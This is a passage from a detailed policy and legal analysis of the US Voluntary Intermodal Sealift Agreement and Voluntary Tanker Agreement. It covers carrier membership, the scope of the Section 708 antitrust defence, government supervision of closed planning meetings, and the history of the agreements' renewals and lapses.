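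The VTA remains open to domestic tankers, but the April 2026 fleet report shows that none of the 56 tankers allowed to trade between US ports is in it. Of the 36 dry cargo ships with the same right, 26 are in VISA.

The difference probably reflects the cargo on offer. Carriers that serve Hawaii and Alaska can win military freight on routes they already sail, because both states have large bases. A tanker that moves petrol from Texas to Florida would gain little from priority for fuel shipments abroad, and it could be called away if it joined. The absence of these tankers may matter little to military planners, since using them would severely disrupt domestic fuel transport, according to MARAD's budget document.

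MARAD also rejected a call for a Navy seat on the planning committee, because the Navy's Military Sealift Command already had one. Another commenter asked whether a minimum number of operators had to join before the committee could meet. MARAD replied only that the committee would meet as soon as practicable.

### Who has joined

| Date | Companies in VISA | Ocean-going ships | Tugs, barges and other vessels |
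|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | 55 | Not given | Not given |
| About 2017 | 55 | 97 | 303 |
| April 2026 | Not given | 101 | Not covered |

The 2012 figure comes from USTRANSCOM's list, *VISA Participants* (2012), and the 2017 figures come from a Maritime Administration fact sheet. The 2026 fleet report counts ships but not tugs and barges, so it cannot show whether the number of companies has changed. The number of ocean-going ships has hardly changed in about nine years.

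A count of companies overstates the number of independent competitors because some companies are affiliates. The 2012 list has separate entries for American President Lines, APL Marine Services and APL Maritime, which belonged to one group. With affiliates counted together, about 14 groups operate the 101 ships on the 2026 list, though tug and barge companies would add to that number. Maersk's American subsidiary manages 23 of the ships, all in the MSP. Matson, which serves Hawaii and Alaska, operates 15, none of them in the MSP.

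The VTA is much smaller. Six companies manage its 14 tankers, with US Marine Management managing five. General Reed's figure of 18 tankers in March 2026 may include tug-and-barge units, which the fleet report omits.

### How voluntary is membership?

A VISA participant can leave by giving the Maritime Administrator 30 days' written notice. If the military has already activated its ships, the participant must complete that work first. It must also honour any separate contracts with the Defense Department. An operator can leave the VTA on a date it chooses by giving written notice, but it must fulfil its existing obligations.

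Operators in the security programmes cannot leave as easily. A carrier with an MSP contract may not withdraw from VISA during the contract's original term, and a TSP operator must stay in the VTA until its contract would have ended. Congress has extended the MSP to 2040, but VISA's text does not make clear whether the "original term" includes extensions. This may matter little in practice, because the law requires MSP operators to belong to an emergency agreement anyway, and VISA is the one the government has designated.

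The payments also give carriers a strong reason to stay. The carrier with six MSP ships would collect about $40 million in fiscal year 2027, and would have to give up that income to leave VISA.

Of the 101 ships in VISA in April 2026, 60 were in the MSP. The other 41 received no yearly payment, but companies that also had MSP ships, or their affiliates, ran nine of them. An MSP contract generally bars a company from leaving VISA, so only the operators of the remaining 32 ships, 26 of which were qualified for domestic trade, were clearly free to leave at a month's notice. These operators would mainly lose priority for military cargo by leaving, and their membership seems voluntary in the ordinary sense.

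The VTA appears to have attracted almost no companies that the government was not already paying. Nine of its 14 tankers were in the TSP, and three more were on long-term charter to Military Sealift Command. US Marine Management ran the remaining two and also had a tanker in the TSP.

The government can lose ships if it fails to pay. If Congress has not funded the TSP by 29 November, the 60th day of the fiscal year, the U.S. Code releases each tanker from its obligations under the programme, and its operator can then move it to another register.

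Participants also have limited control over the terms once they have joined. The Attorney General can modify either agreement in writing, without the carriers' consent, after consulting the FTC, MARAD and USTRANSCOM. A VISA carrier that objects remains bound by the change until it withdraws, and an MSP carrier may be unable to withdraw.

The government can requisition ships even from companies that never joined. According to the VTA text, one purpose of this power is to balance "the economic burden of defense support" among companies in US trade. Non-members whose tankers are requisitioned have no seat on the planning committee and no antitrust protection under the agreement. The government can also requisition foreign-flag ships that Americans own, so moving a ship to a foreign flag does not always protect it.

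## What does the antitrust protection cover, and where does it stop?

A shipping company that joins VISA or the VTA can still be sued or prosecuted under antitrust law. Membership gives it a defence that it can raise once a case has begun, and it must prove that the defence applies.

The Department of Justice (2026) called this protection a "limited antitrust defense" in an announcement about an energy agreement. That phrase is more accurate than the FTC's "limited antitrust exemption" or the "antitrust immunity" in the federal rules on voluntary agreements. True immunity might let a company end a lawsuit at the start. The defence in Section 708(j) depends on what the company did, so the company might have to hand over documents and call witnesses before a court accepted the defence.

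The original 1950 law granted companies immunity for anything they did at the President's request under an approved agreement. In 1975, Congress replaced the immunity with a defence and required companies to prove that they had acted in good faith. A House report later called that requirement "vague and unreasonably difficult", as Toto, Sigillito and Gidley (2020), lawyers at White & Case, recount in *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements*. Congress dropped the requirement in the *Defense Production Act Extension and Amendments of 1991*. The lawyers conclude that today's defence is stronger. Dropping the good-faith requirement did strengthen it, but the 1991 Act also added the condition that the government must have "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement.

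### What a company has to prove

Suppose that the exporter in Houston sues the three carriers that planned together to hand over twelve of their fifteen ships. Under Section 708(j), the carriers would have to prove that:

- they acted to develop or carry out an approved voluntary agreement;
- what they did fell within the agreement's scope (this does not apply to the drafting stage);
- the government had authorised the agreement and actively supervised it;
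- they had complied with Section 708 and the rules made under it;
- they had kept to the agreement's terms.

The exporter could still defeat the defence by showing that the carriers acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) lists this differently, as something companies must disprove, but the statute puts the burden on the exporter.

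The requirement to comply with the rules could cause carriers the most trouble. The federal regulations, published in eCFR as *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950*, require the sponsor to call or approve in advance every meeting at which members discuss problems or make decisions, and a federal employee must attend. If the three carriers settled a detail on a conference call without officials, they would probably have no defence for what they agreed. A gap in the VISA text would not excuse them, because the regulations treat every voluntary agreement as containing the required terms.

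A carrier should not lose all its protection over a mistake like this. The defence applies "only if and to the extent that" a company can show its action was within scope, so a court could protect only part of its conduct. The defence also depends on whether the particular person raising it followed the rules, so a carrier that stayed off the improper call should be able to keep its own defence. The defence is open to "any person", which should include employees who attend meetings as well as their companies.

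The exception for a bad purpose is harder to interpret. Toto and colleagues find little guidance on it and suggest that it covers only actions that companies take solely to break antitrust law and that go beyond the approved agreement. This reading seems too narrow, because a company that goes beyond the agreement has already lost the defence. The exception probably matters more for conduct that looks proper. For example, two carriers might recommend in the planning group that the military take a third carrier's ships, which is within the group's remit, but do so mainly because they want that carrier's customers. An exporter suing the carriers would need evidence of the motive, such as internal emails, and might still have to persuade a court that wanting a rival's customers counts as intending to violate the law.

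### How the two agreements word the defence

Both agreements restate the defence for their members, but their wording differs from each other's and from the statute's.

| | Section 708(j) | VISA text, 2024 | VTA text, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State antitrust law | Covered | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Following the law and rules | "Complied" | "Complied" | "Fully complied" |
| Government's role | Must have authorised and actively supervised the agreement | Not mentioned | Must have directed the particular act, and overseen and approved it |

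Some of these differences matter little. The VTA text cites Section 708(j), so its members should have the statute's defence against state antitrust claims too. VISA doesn't mention supervision, but the statutory condition still applies to its members.

The VTA's rule on the government's role may matter more. The statute requires that officials supervised the agreement, whereas the Maritime Administration requires a tanker operator to show that the agency or USTRANSCOM directed its actions. Suppose the planning group recommends that two carriers prepare to use the same terminal, and the carriers then exchange cargo-handling data on their own initiative. A VISA carrier could argue that the exchange was within the agreement's scope and that officials were supervising the programme. A VTA operator would also have to show that officials told it to exchange the data. Since Section 708(j) protects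 only companies that follow the terms of their agreement, a court would probably hold the operator to this stricter test.

The 2020 draft of the pandemic agreement on medical supplies had a similar limit. According to the Congressional Research Service, it protected only acts that a Federal Emergency Management Agency official oversaw and approved. The antitrust agencies may have come to prefer such wording, although the VISA text they reviewed in 2024 doesn't include it.

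Under the VTA, if anyone on the planning committee doubts whether the defence covers a proposed action, the officials who chair the committee can ask the Attorney General for an opinion. VISA has no such procedure. An opinion would reassure operators about the risk of prosecution, but it would not bind an exporter who sued them.

### Planning on standby, sharing ships after a call-up

VISA's planning group can recommend that carriers share ships, but the carriers need a separate Carrier Coordination Agreement to have the antitrust defence when they share ships, equipment or terminals, or coordinate ship movements. Under the Maritime Administration's 2024 text, a carrier outside VISA can also be a party to such an agreement, which is useful if, for example, the best terminal for loading tanks belongs to a carrier that never joined.

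Each Carrier Coordination Agreement needs its own approval. The Maritime Administrator and the Attorney General must apply the same tests they applied to VISA. MARAD promises to work with the Justice Department to speed up approval, but the text sets no deadline.

Carriers can seek approval for an agreement to share ships at any time, including peacetime, but they can put it into effect only after the military has activated a stage of VISA or asked for volunteers. Until then, the antitrust defence covers planning how to share ships but not the sharing itself. The restriction makes sense because if rivals pooled their ships in peacetime, customers would lose some competition and the military would gain little.

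The threshold for sharing is fairly low, however. A request for volunteers comes before Stage I, and the text sets no minimum size for it. A modest request could therefore let carriers begin sharing ships, unless the Attorney General had insisted on a higher threshold in the agreement itself.

It is less clear how the defence applies while carriers negotiate a Carrier Coordination Agreement. Section 708(j) protects companies that are developing a "plan of action" under an existing voluntary agreement, which a Carrier Coordination Agreement seems to be. But the regulations date from 1981, ten years before Congress added plans of action to Section 708, and they set out a procedure only for developing voluntary agreements. That procedure requires the sponsor to chair the meetings and the Justice Department and the FTC to attend. Carriers that negotiated in private would be taking a risk, and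 the safest course would be to treat the Carrier Coordination Agreement like a new voluntary agreement.

The VTA has no equivalent of these side agreements. Instead, operators share tankers when MARAD asks them to. MARAD can ask in order to even out their contributions, or to prevent an activation from leaving one operator much less able than the others to serve its civilian customers. Because the request comes from MARAD, an operator that complied should have little difficulty proving that officials directed the sharing.

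### Five cases

The table shows how Section 708 applies to the three carriers on the Gulf Coast route, but not whether another law might protect them.

| What the carriers do | On standby | After a call-up or a request for volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a plan in the planning group | Covered | Covered |
| Fix freight rates for commercial customers | Not covered | Not covered |
| Share ships under an approved Carrier Coordination Agreement | Not covered | Covered |
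| Share ships without an approved agreement | Not covered | Not covered |
| Act after leaving VISA | Covered only to fulfil earlier obligations | Covered only to fulfil earlier obligations |

#### Recommending a plan

The antitrust defence should cover sharing capacity data and recommending which ships to hand over, because both are part of the planning group's work. VISA bans the group from discussing Defense Department contract rates, so the defence would not cover those talks.

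The carriers' later use of the information is a harder problem. Antitrust law mainly targets agreements between companies, so an exporter would struggle to challenge a carrier that used what it had learned to raise its own prices. The defence would protect the earlier exchange of information. VISA carriers could therefore gain a commercial advantage from a properly run meeting without breaking any rule in the agreement.

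#### Fixing commercial rates

No part of VISA allows carriers to agree on what they charge commercial customers. If an activation caused a shortage of ships and the carriers agreed on a common surcharge for those customers, they would be acting outside the agreement's scope. An exporter challenging the surcharge would not need to prove that the carriers had a bad purpose.

#### Sharing ships with approval

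Suppose the Attorney General has approved an agreement under which the third carrier keeps three ships on the route and carries everyone's remaining customers. The military activates Stage I, and the carriers follow the agreement. An exporter who lost a regular sailing could sue, but the carriers should have a good defence. It can cover commercial as well as military cargo, because one purpose of these agreements is to reduce disruption to civilian trade. If the carriers also used the activation to cut their sailings to Brazil, which the agreement did not mention, they would have no defence for those cuts.

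#### Sharing ships without approval

If the carriers made the same arrangement without seeking approval, they could not use Section 708 as a defense, even if a USTRANSCOM officer had told them it was a good idea. The arrangement might still be legal. VISA leaves carriers free to cooperate in any way that is already lawful, so they could defend it under the rule of reason or rely on shipping law.

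#### Acting after withdrawal

If a carrier's withdrawal from VISA takes effect on 31 March, the antitrust defence still covers military cargo it moves in May under an obligation from February, but not a call in June to compare spare capacity with a former partner. The defence also covers what the carrier did as a member, even if the lawsuit comes years later.

The antitrust defence is less certain if the government ends the whole agreement. VISA and the VTA both state that members will keep the defence while they finish their existing obligations. Under the regulations, however, no immunity applies to "any act or omission occurring after the termination of the voluntary agreement", and any provision inconsistent with the regulations is void. A carrier halfway through a military voyage might therefore lose the defence. Officials could avoid the problem by waiting until existing operations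 had finished before ending the agreement.

### What shipping law already allows

The Shipping Act of 1984 exempts agreements that carriers file with the Federal Maritime Commission from antitrust law. One type is the vessel sharing agreement, under which shipping lines sell space on one another's ships but still compete for customers. Carriers must file a "true copy" of each agreement, according to *46 U.S. Code § 40301. Application*. The Commission's guide also describes agreements that let carriers and terminal operators share terminals.

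This route can cover conduct that Section 708 does not. A filed agreement can operate in peacetime, without a call-up. It can also cover prices, since the *U.S. Shipping Act* provides for "conferences", groups of ocean common carriers that cooperate and may use a common tariff. An agreement on freight rates that has no defence under VISA could therefore be lawful if the carriers had filed it and it had taken effect.

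Under VISA, a participant can use these arrangements to meet part of its military commitment with space on a partner's ship if MARAD and USTRANSCOM agree and the participant can show that it has adequate control over the space. It remains responsible to the Defense Department for the cargo. MARAD and the Defense Department also promise to support agreements that participants file with the Commission in connection with VISA, including ones for the standby period.

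For a container line that sails between the United States and Europe, Section 708 adds less than it first appears to. It lets the line discuss military plans, including classified ones, and share ships under terms it might not want to file with the Commission.

Section 708 matters more to operators outside the filing system. These include contract carriers, chemical parcel tanker operators, and operators of "ocean tramp" ships, which sail wherever they find cargo. The Act's filing system applies to foreign trade, so it also offers little to a carrier that sails only between the mainland and Hawaii. VISA asks owners of ships qualified for domestic trade to use Carrier Coordination Agreements or other arrangements, where feasible, to keep serving their customers during an activation.

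When Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd proposed the Gemini Cooperation Agreement to coordinate their capacity, the Department of Justice told the Commission that the agreement posed "a serious risk of anticompetitive effects" and that the department had long opposed the general exemption for agreements among international carriers. The department is worried about what the Commission's rules call "capacity rationalization", meaning a joint cut to, or limit on, the ships or space that carriers offer. The three carriers' plan to cut sailings from fifteen ships to three would be an extreme example. If Congress repealed the exemption, Section 708 would become much more valuable to the large container lines.

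### Claims that the defence may not reach

The defence in section 708(j) applies to claims under the federal antitrust laws "or any similar law of any State". It may not cover the claims that class action lawyers often add under state consumer protection law or for unjust enrichment (recovering money that a defendant gained unfairly).

Toto and colleagues argue that the protection should extend to state-law claims, because these are often substitutes for antitrust claims and allowing them would defeat the purpose of the law. They cite a federal judge in Connecticut who refused to let plaintiffs in a drug-pricing case use a long list of state-law claims to get around antitrust limits. They also argue that federal law overrides state laws that interfere with the DPA.

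The Congressional Research Service doubts that the section 708 defence covers consumer protection claims. The section defines "antitrust laws" to include the ban on unfair methods of competition in the FTC's governing statute, but not the adjacent ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which mainly concerns consumer protection. The Service also cites a price-fixing case against generic drug makers in which a court allowed state antitrust and consumer protection claims to proceed together. In 2020 the Service suggested that Congress could extend the defence to consumer claims. Its reading of the text is the more convincing one. Carriers have a stronger argument that federal law overrides state claims, at least where a claim would punish them for doing what an approved agreement required.

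The defence also does not apply under competition law outside the United States. If the American subsidiaries of Maersk, Hapag-Lloyd and CMA CGM shared ships under VISA and raised costs for shippers in Europe, Section 708 would give them no defence before a European regulator.

No court appears to have applied the Section 708 defence. Toto and colleagues and the Congressional Research Service both discussed it in detail in 2020, and neither cited a case that applied it. Carriers therefore cannot know how closely officials must supervise an agreement for it to be "actively" supervised, or whether they would lose the defence over a minor breach of the rules. Congress changed "fully complied" to "complied" in the statute in 1991, which may mean that a minor breach is excusable, but the VTA text still has the older phrase.

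There may be no cases because the prospect of the defence discourages lawsuits, because customers know too little about closed meetings to sue, or because the meetings have done them no harm. Carriers have joined VISA without knowing how a court would treat them, though some, such as the lines with ships in the Maritime Security Program, had little choice but to join.

Section 708(j) covers planning on standby, even though the law still does not explicitly recognise a "standby voluntary agreement", a gap that Analytic Sciences' *Options and Cost of Improving Industrial Responsiveness* (1985), a consultancy's report for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, noted. The section protects actions that "develop or carry out" an agreement and does not require an emergency. Planning is one of the purposes of VISA and the VTA, so members that plan on standby are carrying out those agreements.

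### Protection when a carrier breaks a contract

A carrier that hands over its ships may fail to deliver its customers' cargo. Section 708(o), which Congress also added in 1991, provides a separate defence against breach-of-contract lawsuits. It applies if the main cause of the breach was something the carrier did "during an emergency" to carry out an approved agreement.

Suppose a carrier promises to move 200 containers to Rotterdam and the military takes the ship. The carrier could use the defence, but it would still have to limit the customer's losses as much as possible, for example by finding space on another line. If an engine failure had already made the ship three weeks late, the customer could argue that the military was not the main cause of the breach.

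The VISA text extends the defence to actions that carriers take "in imminent anticipation of an emergency". Those words are not in Section 708, and a court might disregard them. The statute also does not define "emergency". A carrier that volunteered a ship before a war began, as the military would hope, might not be able to rely on the defence. The VTA text does not mention the defence, but the statute applies to any approved agreement, so tanker operators should have it too.

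Carriers are also protected if MARAD allocates their ships in Stage III. Under Section 707 of the DPA, a company is not liable for damages that result from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In this respect, a carrier that acts under a government order has more legal protection than one that volunteers.

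## Who supervises the agreements, and what does the public see?

Carriers have the antitrust defence only if the government actively supervises their agreement. MARAD and USTRANSCOM run the planning meetings, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) oversees MARAD's work as sponsor, and the Justice Department and the FTC watch for harm to competition. The public may attend the meetings and read the records, but there are broad exceptions, and most of the meetings MARAD has reported were closed.

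### What the rules require

Regulations from 1981, 44 CFR part 332, govern every agreement under Section 708. The eCFR text places sponsors under the "direction and control" of FEMA's administrator. The administrator must also approve a sponsor's certification that an agreement is necessary before the Attorney General considers it. Under the VISA text, MARAD will report to FEMA "as required" on the agreement's status and use, with no set schedule.

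Under the regulations and the two agreements, a planning meeting should run as follows:

1. MARAD calls the meeting or approves it in advance. The MARAD and USTRANSCOM officials who chair it set the agenda and must keep to it.
2. MARAD tells the Attorney General, the chair of the FTC and FEMA the time, place and nature of the meeting beforehand, and sends them the proposed agenda.
3. MARAD publishes a notice in the Federal Register. For an open meeting, the notice must appear reasonably far in advance. For a closed one, it must appear within ten days of the meeting and give the reasons for closing it.
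4. At least one federal employee attends. A temporary consultant does not count.
5. The chairs keep a record of the meeting, and the carriers keep their own papers for five years.

Congress is also supposed to receive written notice before each meeting. Congress added that requirement to the U.S. Code in 1991, but the regulations still do not include it.

Besides minutes, the five-year rule covers any message about carrying out the agreement that a carrier exchanges with another participant or anyone else in the industry. If the three Gulf Coast carriers emailed each other about which ships to hand over after a meeting, they would have to keep the emails and show them to MARAD, the Justice Department or the FTC on reasonable notice. Antitrust officials could therefore read them without first opening a case.

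Once officials have a copy of a document, the public can request it. Officials may withhold records or close meetings only to protect classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, or trade secrets and confidential business information. Under the regulations, carriers mark the passages they want kept confidential and explain why. The VISA text appears to give carriers more control, because it directs officials to withhold whatever a participant identifies as confidential business data.

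A person who is refused access can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The government must justify withholding the records, and the judge considers the question afresh and can read them in private. These provisions matter more because Congress exempted Section 708 agreements from the general law on advisory committees, which normally requires open meetings.

Under the rules, MARAD has one private channel: it can meet a single carrier without publishing a notice if they meet only to exchange information. MARAD must promptly send copies of the information to the Justice Department, the FTC and FEMA. This is probably the safest way to collect sensitive data, since each carrier can report its spare capacity without telling its rivals.

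### How the two agreements differ

| | VISA, 2024 | VTA, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Record of each meeting | Full verbatim transcript under one clause, "transcript or other record" under another | Written summary or other record |
| Who gets the record | Attorney General and FTC chair, and participants on request | Attorney General, FTC chair and all participants |
| Justice Department and FTC staff | No role described at meetings | May attend and review proposed actions, and must warn of problems |
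| Published list of members | Periodically | Every year |

The regulations require a verbatim transcript only for meetings that develop an agreement, so the Maritime Administration was allowed to use a summary instead in the VTA. If an exporter claimed in court that a carrier had mentioned its commercial freight rates in a meeting, a transcript would show whether it had. A summary might leave out a passing remark, especially if the officials who chaired the meeting wrote it. Carriers also have reason to want a transcript, because they have to prove that they stayed within the agreement.

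The tanker agreement is stricter in other respects. Under the Maritime Administration's 2022 text, Justice Department and FTC staff can ask to review any proposed action, and they must warn the committee as soon as they think an action falls outside the antitrust protection. When operators have to share sensitive data with each other, the chairs must put safeguards on how the recipients use it and pass it on.

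The two antitrust agencies can also attend VISA meetings, because the regulations allow it for every agreement. However, the Maritime Administration's 2024 VISA text does not describe what they should do there. MARAD could have copied the stronger provisions from the tanker text, which appeared two years earlier, and it did not explain in its notice why it left them out.

### What the antitrust agencies must do

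After the Justice Department and the FTC help set up an agreement, Section 708 requires the Attorney General and the FTC chair to monitor whether it serves national defence, whether participants follow its terms and the rules, and whether competition suffers. The FTC describes this work using the example of an agreement to supply ships to the military.

The law also requires two yearly reports to Congress and the President. The Attorney General reports on whether the agreements tend to reduce competition, hurt small businesses or concentrate economic power. The sponsor describes each agreement and what it has contributed to national defence. Neither has to be published, and no public copy of an Attorney General's report on the sealift agreements has turned up. Congress may have received such reports, but the public can read little about the Justice Department's view of VISA beyond the short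 notice the department publishes at each renewal.

Congress gave the agencies most of these duties in 1975, and the change drew some criticism. A paper from the time, now at the Ford Library Museum, noted that the bill involved both agencies in every aspect of policy and review, "even when unrelated to the protection of anti-trust laws".

### The Attorney General's power to change an agreement

The Attorney General can modify or end either agreement without going to court. MARAD can also modify or end an agreement if FEMA agrees or directs it to, after consulting the Justice Department and the FTC. The carriers can propose changes, but even a change that the carriers, MARAD and USTRANSCOM all want needs the approval of the Attorney General and the FTC chair.

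A change takes effect at once. If the Attorney General removed terminal sharing from the agreement on 1 March, carriers sharing a terminal under an approved plan would keep the defence for what they did in February, but under the regulations they would have none for sharing it on 2 March. The VISA text promises that no change will remove the defence for obligations that carriers have already taken on, but the statute does not. A carrier would therefore be safer if the Attorney General wrote a transition period into the change.

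The power to change the agreements' terms is the government's strongest tool for supervising them, because the carriers have already accepted it. There is no public sign that an Attorney General has used it on VISA. MARAD's history of the text since 1997 lists only MARAD's own revisions and extensions. The power is of little use unless the Attorney General knows what happens in the meetings.

### What the meeting notices show

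The Federal Register contains notices of at least nine meetings of the VISA planning group between 1998 and 2020. MARAD announced the first in advance, in *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement/Joint Planning Advisory Group* (1998), and reported the other eight afterwards. It published six of those eight notices under the title *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA)/Joint Planning Advisory Group (JPAG)*, in June 1999, May 2001, December 2002, January 2004, May 2006 and September 2007. The other two, from 2015 and 2020, cover classified sessions at Scott Air Force Base.

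At least seven of the nine meetings were closed:

| Meeting | Carriers present | Reason for closing | Days until notice appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 1999 | 12 of 35 | Classified information | 14 |
| 9–11 December 2002 | 22 of 52 | To practise procedures for an operational meeting | 19 |
| 8–9 January 2004 | 21 of 57 | Nature of the information, clearance needed | 17 |
| 28 March 2006 | 19 of 52 | Nature of the information, clearance needed | 44 |
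| 21–24 August 2007 | 18 of 52 | Nature of the information, clearance needed | 28 |
| 2–3 June 2015 | Not given | Classified information | 28 |
| 14 January 2020 | Not given | Classified information | 10 |

The meeting of 19 April 2001 was probably closed as well, since MARAD reported it only afterwards, on 1 May.

MARAD missed the ten-day limit for six of the seven notices. The 1999 delay was minor, as an official signed the notice on the eighth day and it was published six days later. The notice of the March 2006 meeting took more than six weeks. The carriers should not lose their antitrust defence over late notices, because publishing them was MARAD's job. But the deadline is one of the few supervision rules that an outsider can check.

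The reason given for closing the 2002 meeting, practising procedures, is also doubtful because it is not one of the three grounds in the regulations. The meeting may well have qualified for closure anyway, since MARAD asked attendees to provide security clearances in advance and the briefings covered ammunition shipments and the protection of forces.

The notices have become less informative. The Maritime Administration named the companies that attended in 2006 and 2007, and 15 of the 18 companies at the 2007 meeting had also been there the year before. In 2015 and 2020 it listed every VISA member, including 53 carriers in 2020, without identifying which ones attended.

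None of the seven notices lists anyone from the Justice Department or the FTC as attending. MARAD told both agencies about the 2020 meeting beforehand, but neither is among the government attendees named in the notice, which include the Coast Guard, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Department of Homeland Security. The lists may be incomplete, and the agencies may have read the transcripts instead, though no public record shows that they did.

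There may have been more meetings than the notices list. An official at the 2007 meeting mentioned a tabletop exercise in July 2006, but no notice of it has turned up. No notice of a planning group meeting after January 2020 has turned up either, although officials led more than 80 people through an online exercise a year later. That exercise may not have counted as a meeting of the group.

No notice of a meeting of the VTA's Tanker Requirements Committee has turned up either. The Maritime Administration's *MARAD Federal Register Notices* lists the 2022 renewal of the tanker agreement but no committee meeting. That page is a selection and ends in December 2022, so it is weak evidence. Either the committee has not met, in which case the operators have done no joint planning under the agreement, or it has met and the notices are missing or hard to find.

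### Has anyone audited the supervision?

In 2018, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed government support for US-flag ships in international trade. In 2022, it reviewed how well MARAD monitored and enforced the rules that reserve government cargo for those ships. Neither review set out to examine the antitrust supervision of VISA's planning meetings.

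No public audit of that supervision has turned up, whether by the GAO, an inspector general or the Justice Department. One could exist but be classified, because it would cover classified meetings. The public has no independent account of whether the carriers kept to the agenda.

### Is secrecy a problem?

The case for worrying about these meetings is fairly strong. Competitors, largely the same companies in 2006 and 2007, discussed capacity in closed meetings. Shippers have no seat in the planning group, and an exporter who wanted to attend would usually have learned of the meeting after it was over. Some meetings also came close to the contract talks that the current VISA text bans from the group. The 2002 meeting included an exercise on the sealift contracting process, and the 2007 exercise covered the contracts needed for an activation. Carriers can explain how a contract works without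 discussing its price, but only someone who had read the transcript could say whether they avoided discussing prices.

Defenders of closed meetings can argue that an enemy would gain a great deal from knowing which ships would load at which ports and when, and that officials are always in the room. USTRANSCOM is also the carriers' customer and would pay more if they colluded on military rates. The meetings also seem to be infrequent, with nine in 22 years, and the 1999 meeting was a 90-minute video conference. Container lines that wanted to coordinate their capacity would have better opportunities under the agreements they file with the Federal Maritime Commission.

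Secrecy justifies excluding the public, but it does not explain why the antitrust agencies are missing from the attendance lists. The officials who do attend are not neutral on every question. MARAD's mission includes promoting the US-flag fleet, and USTRANSCOM's main concern is getting enough ships. Neither would pay if commercial freight rates rose, so the exporter in Houston has less protection in these meetings than the military does.

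A Justice Department or FTC lawyer with a security clearance could sit in the meetings and report whether the carriers stayed within the rules, without revealing anything about the war plans. The regulations already allow lawyers from both agencies to attend, and the Attorney General could publish the lawyer's conclusion in the yearly report the law requires.

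## How are the agreements renewed, and what happens when one lapses?

If MARAD and the Attorney General do not renew an agreement by the end of its five-year term, its members lose the antitrust defence for anything new they do together. MARAD has kept renewing VISA since 1997, although the latest renewal came only five days before the agreement was due to expire. MARAD let the VTA lapse in 2013 and took nine years to replace it.

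| Year | VISA | VTA |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Did not exist | MARAD publishes the text |
| 1995 | MARAD publishes a revised draft | 1983 text |
| 1997 | Takes effect for two years | 1983 text |
| 2008 | Two-year extensions | MARAD publishes a revised text |
| 2013 | In force | Lapses |
| 2014 | Extended to 1 October 2019 | Lapsed |
| 2019 | Extended to 1 October 2024 | MARAD publishes a new draft |
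| 2022 | In force | New text takes effect for five years |
| 2024 | Extended to 1 October 2029 | In force |

### From two-year terms to five

MARAD published its first draft of VISA on 17 August 1994 and held a public meeting two weeks later. It then took two and a half years to put the agreement into effect. According to MARAD's October 1995 notice, the Justice Department and the FTC had accepted a revised text by then. But officials and carriers thought Stages I and II needed more work, so MARAD planned to start with Stage III commitments alone.

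The 1995 text would have let carriers divide up business more freely than the version that followed. It allowed "pooling", which meant dividing cargo, revenues, losses, ships or trade routes by a formula, although members of a pool could not discuss their commercial rates. The Maritime Administration's (MARAD) final text of February 1997 replaced pooling with Carrier Coordination Agreements, which cover shared ships, equipment and terminals but not revenues or routes. MARAD gave no reason for the change, but splitting revenues and routes is much closer to the market division that courts treat as illegal per se.

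VISA's first term ran for two years, to February 1999, and MARAD then extended the agreement every two years. In 2009 Congress amended the DPA so that each voluntary agreement expires five years after it takes effect.

MARAD has sometimes published a renewal late. It published a text on 24 March 2010 and treated it as valid until 1 October 2014, which suggests that it counted the five years from the 2009 amendment. It published the next extension, to October 2019, on 29 October 2014, four weeks after the old term ended.

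If a carrier had been sued over a planning meeting held in those four weeks, it would have had to prove that an approved agreement was in force. It could probably have done so if the Attorney General had made the finding before 1 October, but the 2014 notice does not date it. The Justice Department now publishes the date of its letter, which makes the timing easier to check.

### What a missed deadline would have meant in 2024

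The Justice Department signed its latest finding on VISA on Thursday 26 September 2024, with two full working days left before the old term ended the following Tuesday. The department also had to publish the finding, since, according to its 2022 Federal Register notice on the tanker agreement, that agreement could take effect only after publication. The public record does not show why the signature came so late, and the agencies may have settled the substance months earlier.

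If VISA had expired, carriers would still have had their ships and their contracts with USTRANSCOM, and the military could still have asked for volunteers. But Section 708 would no longer have protected the three Gulf Coast carriers when they met to compare spare capacity. If they had been sharing ships under a Carrier Coordination Agreement, they would have had to stop or risk a lawsuit.

A lapse might also have put the Maritime Security Program's payments for 60 ships, now $390 million a year, in doubt, because the program's operators must belong to VISA. MARAD and the carriers therefore had a strong reason to renew the agreement on time.

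### How the tanker agreement lapsed

The VTA is older than VISA. MARAD published its text on 25 August 1983 and did not publish a new agreement until 4 September 2008. It had proposed the revision in July 2007 (printed in the Federal Register directly after an unrelated notice, *Requested Administrative Waiver of the Coastwise Trade Laws*, 2007) and held a public meeting on the draft that August.

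The law firm Cozen O'Connor (2019) described the Voluntary Tanker Agreement as "dormant since 2013", which fits a five-year term that began in 2008. I found no published explanation for the lapse. In the introduction to its *Renewal of the Voluntary Tanker Agreement Program; Agreement Development Proposal* (2019), the Maritime Administration called the new text a renewal and did not mention the gap.

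Few people may have minded the VTA's lapse because tanker operators may no longer have needed it to stay out of the Sealift Readiness Program, under which carriers committed ships to the military before VISA. The 2007 tanker draft exempted members' ships from that programme, and an operator that left the VTA would have come under it again. By 2014 the programme was no longer active, as the Maritime Administration noted in its VISA text. If it had already ended when the VTA came up for renewal, operators had lost one of their main reasons to belong.

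Money may matter more. Tankers had no dedicated payment programme in 2013, so a lapse threatened few companies' income, whereas the Maritime Security Program paid some of the companies in VISA. This explanation rests on a comparison of only two agreements, and the real cause could have been something else, such as a staff shortage.

#### What operators and the military lost

Tanker operators lost the antitrust defence for planning together, their seats on the committee that advised the government, and the rule that divided any call for tankers among the members in proportion to their tonnage. The government could still have requisitioned ships in a war.

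They probably lost little cargo, because the promise of first claim on the military's fuel dates only from the 2022 text.

The military lost its advance claim on commercial tankers. Until it had a new agreement, it would have had to use ships it already controlled, charter others on the market, or requisition them. MARAD required former members to reapply because the text had changed, and operators could not sign the contingency contract until the end of 2023. The military therefore went about ten years without a working agreement.

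#### Why the government brought it back

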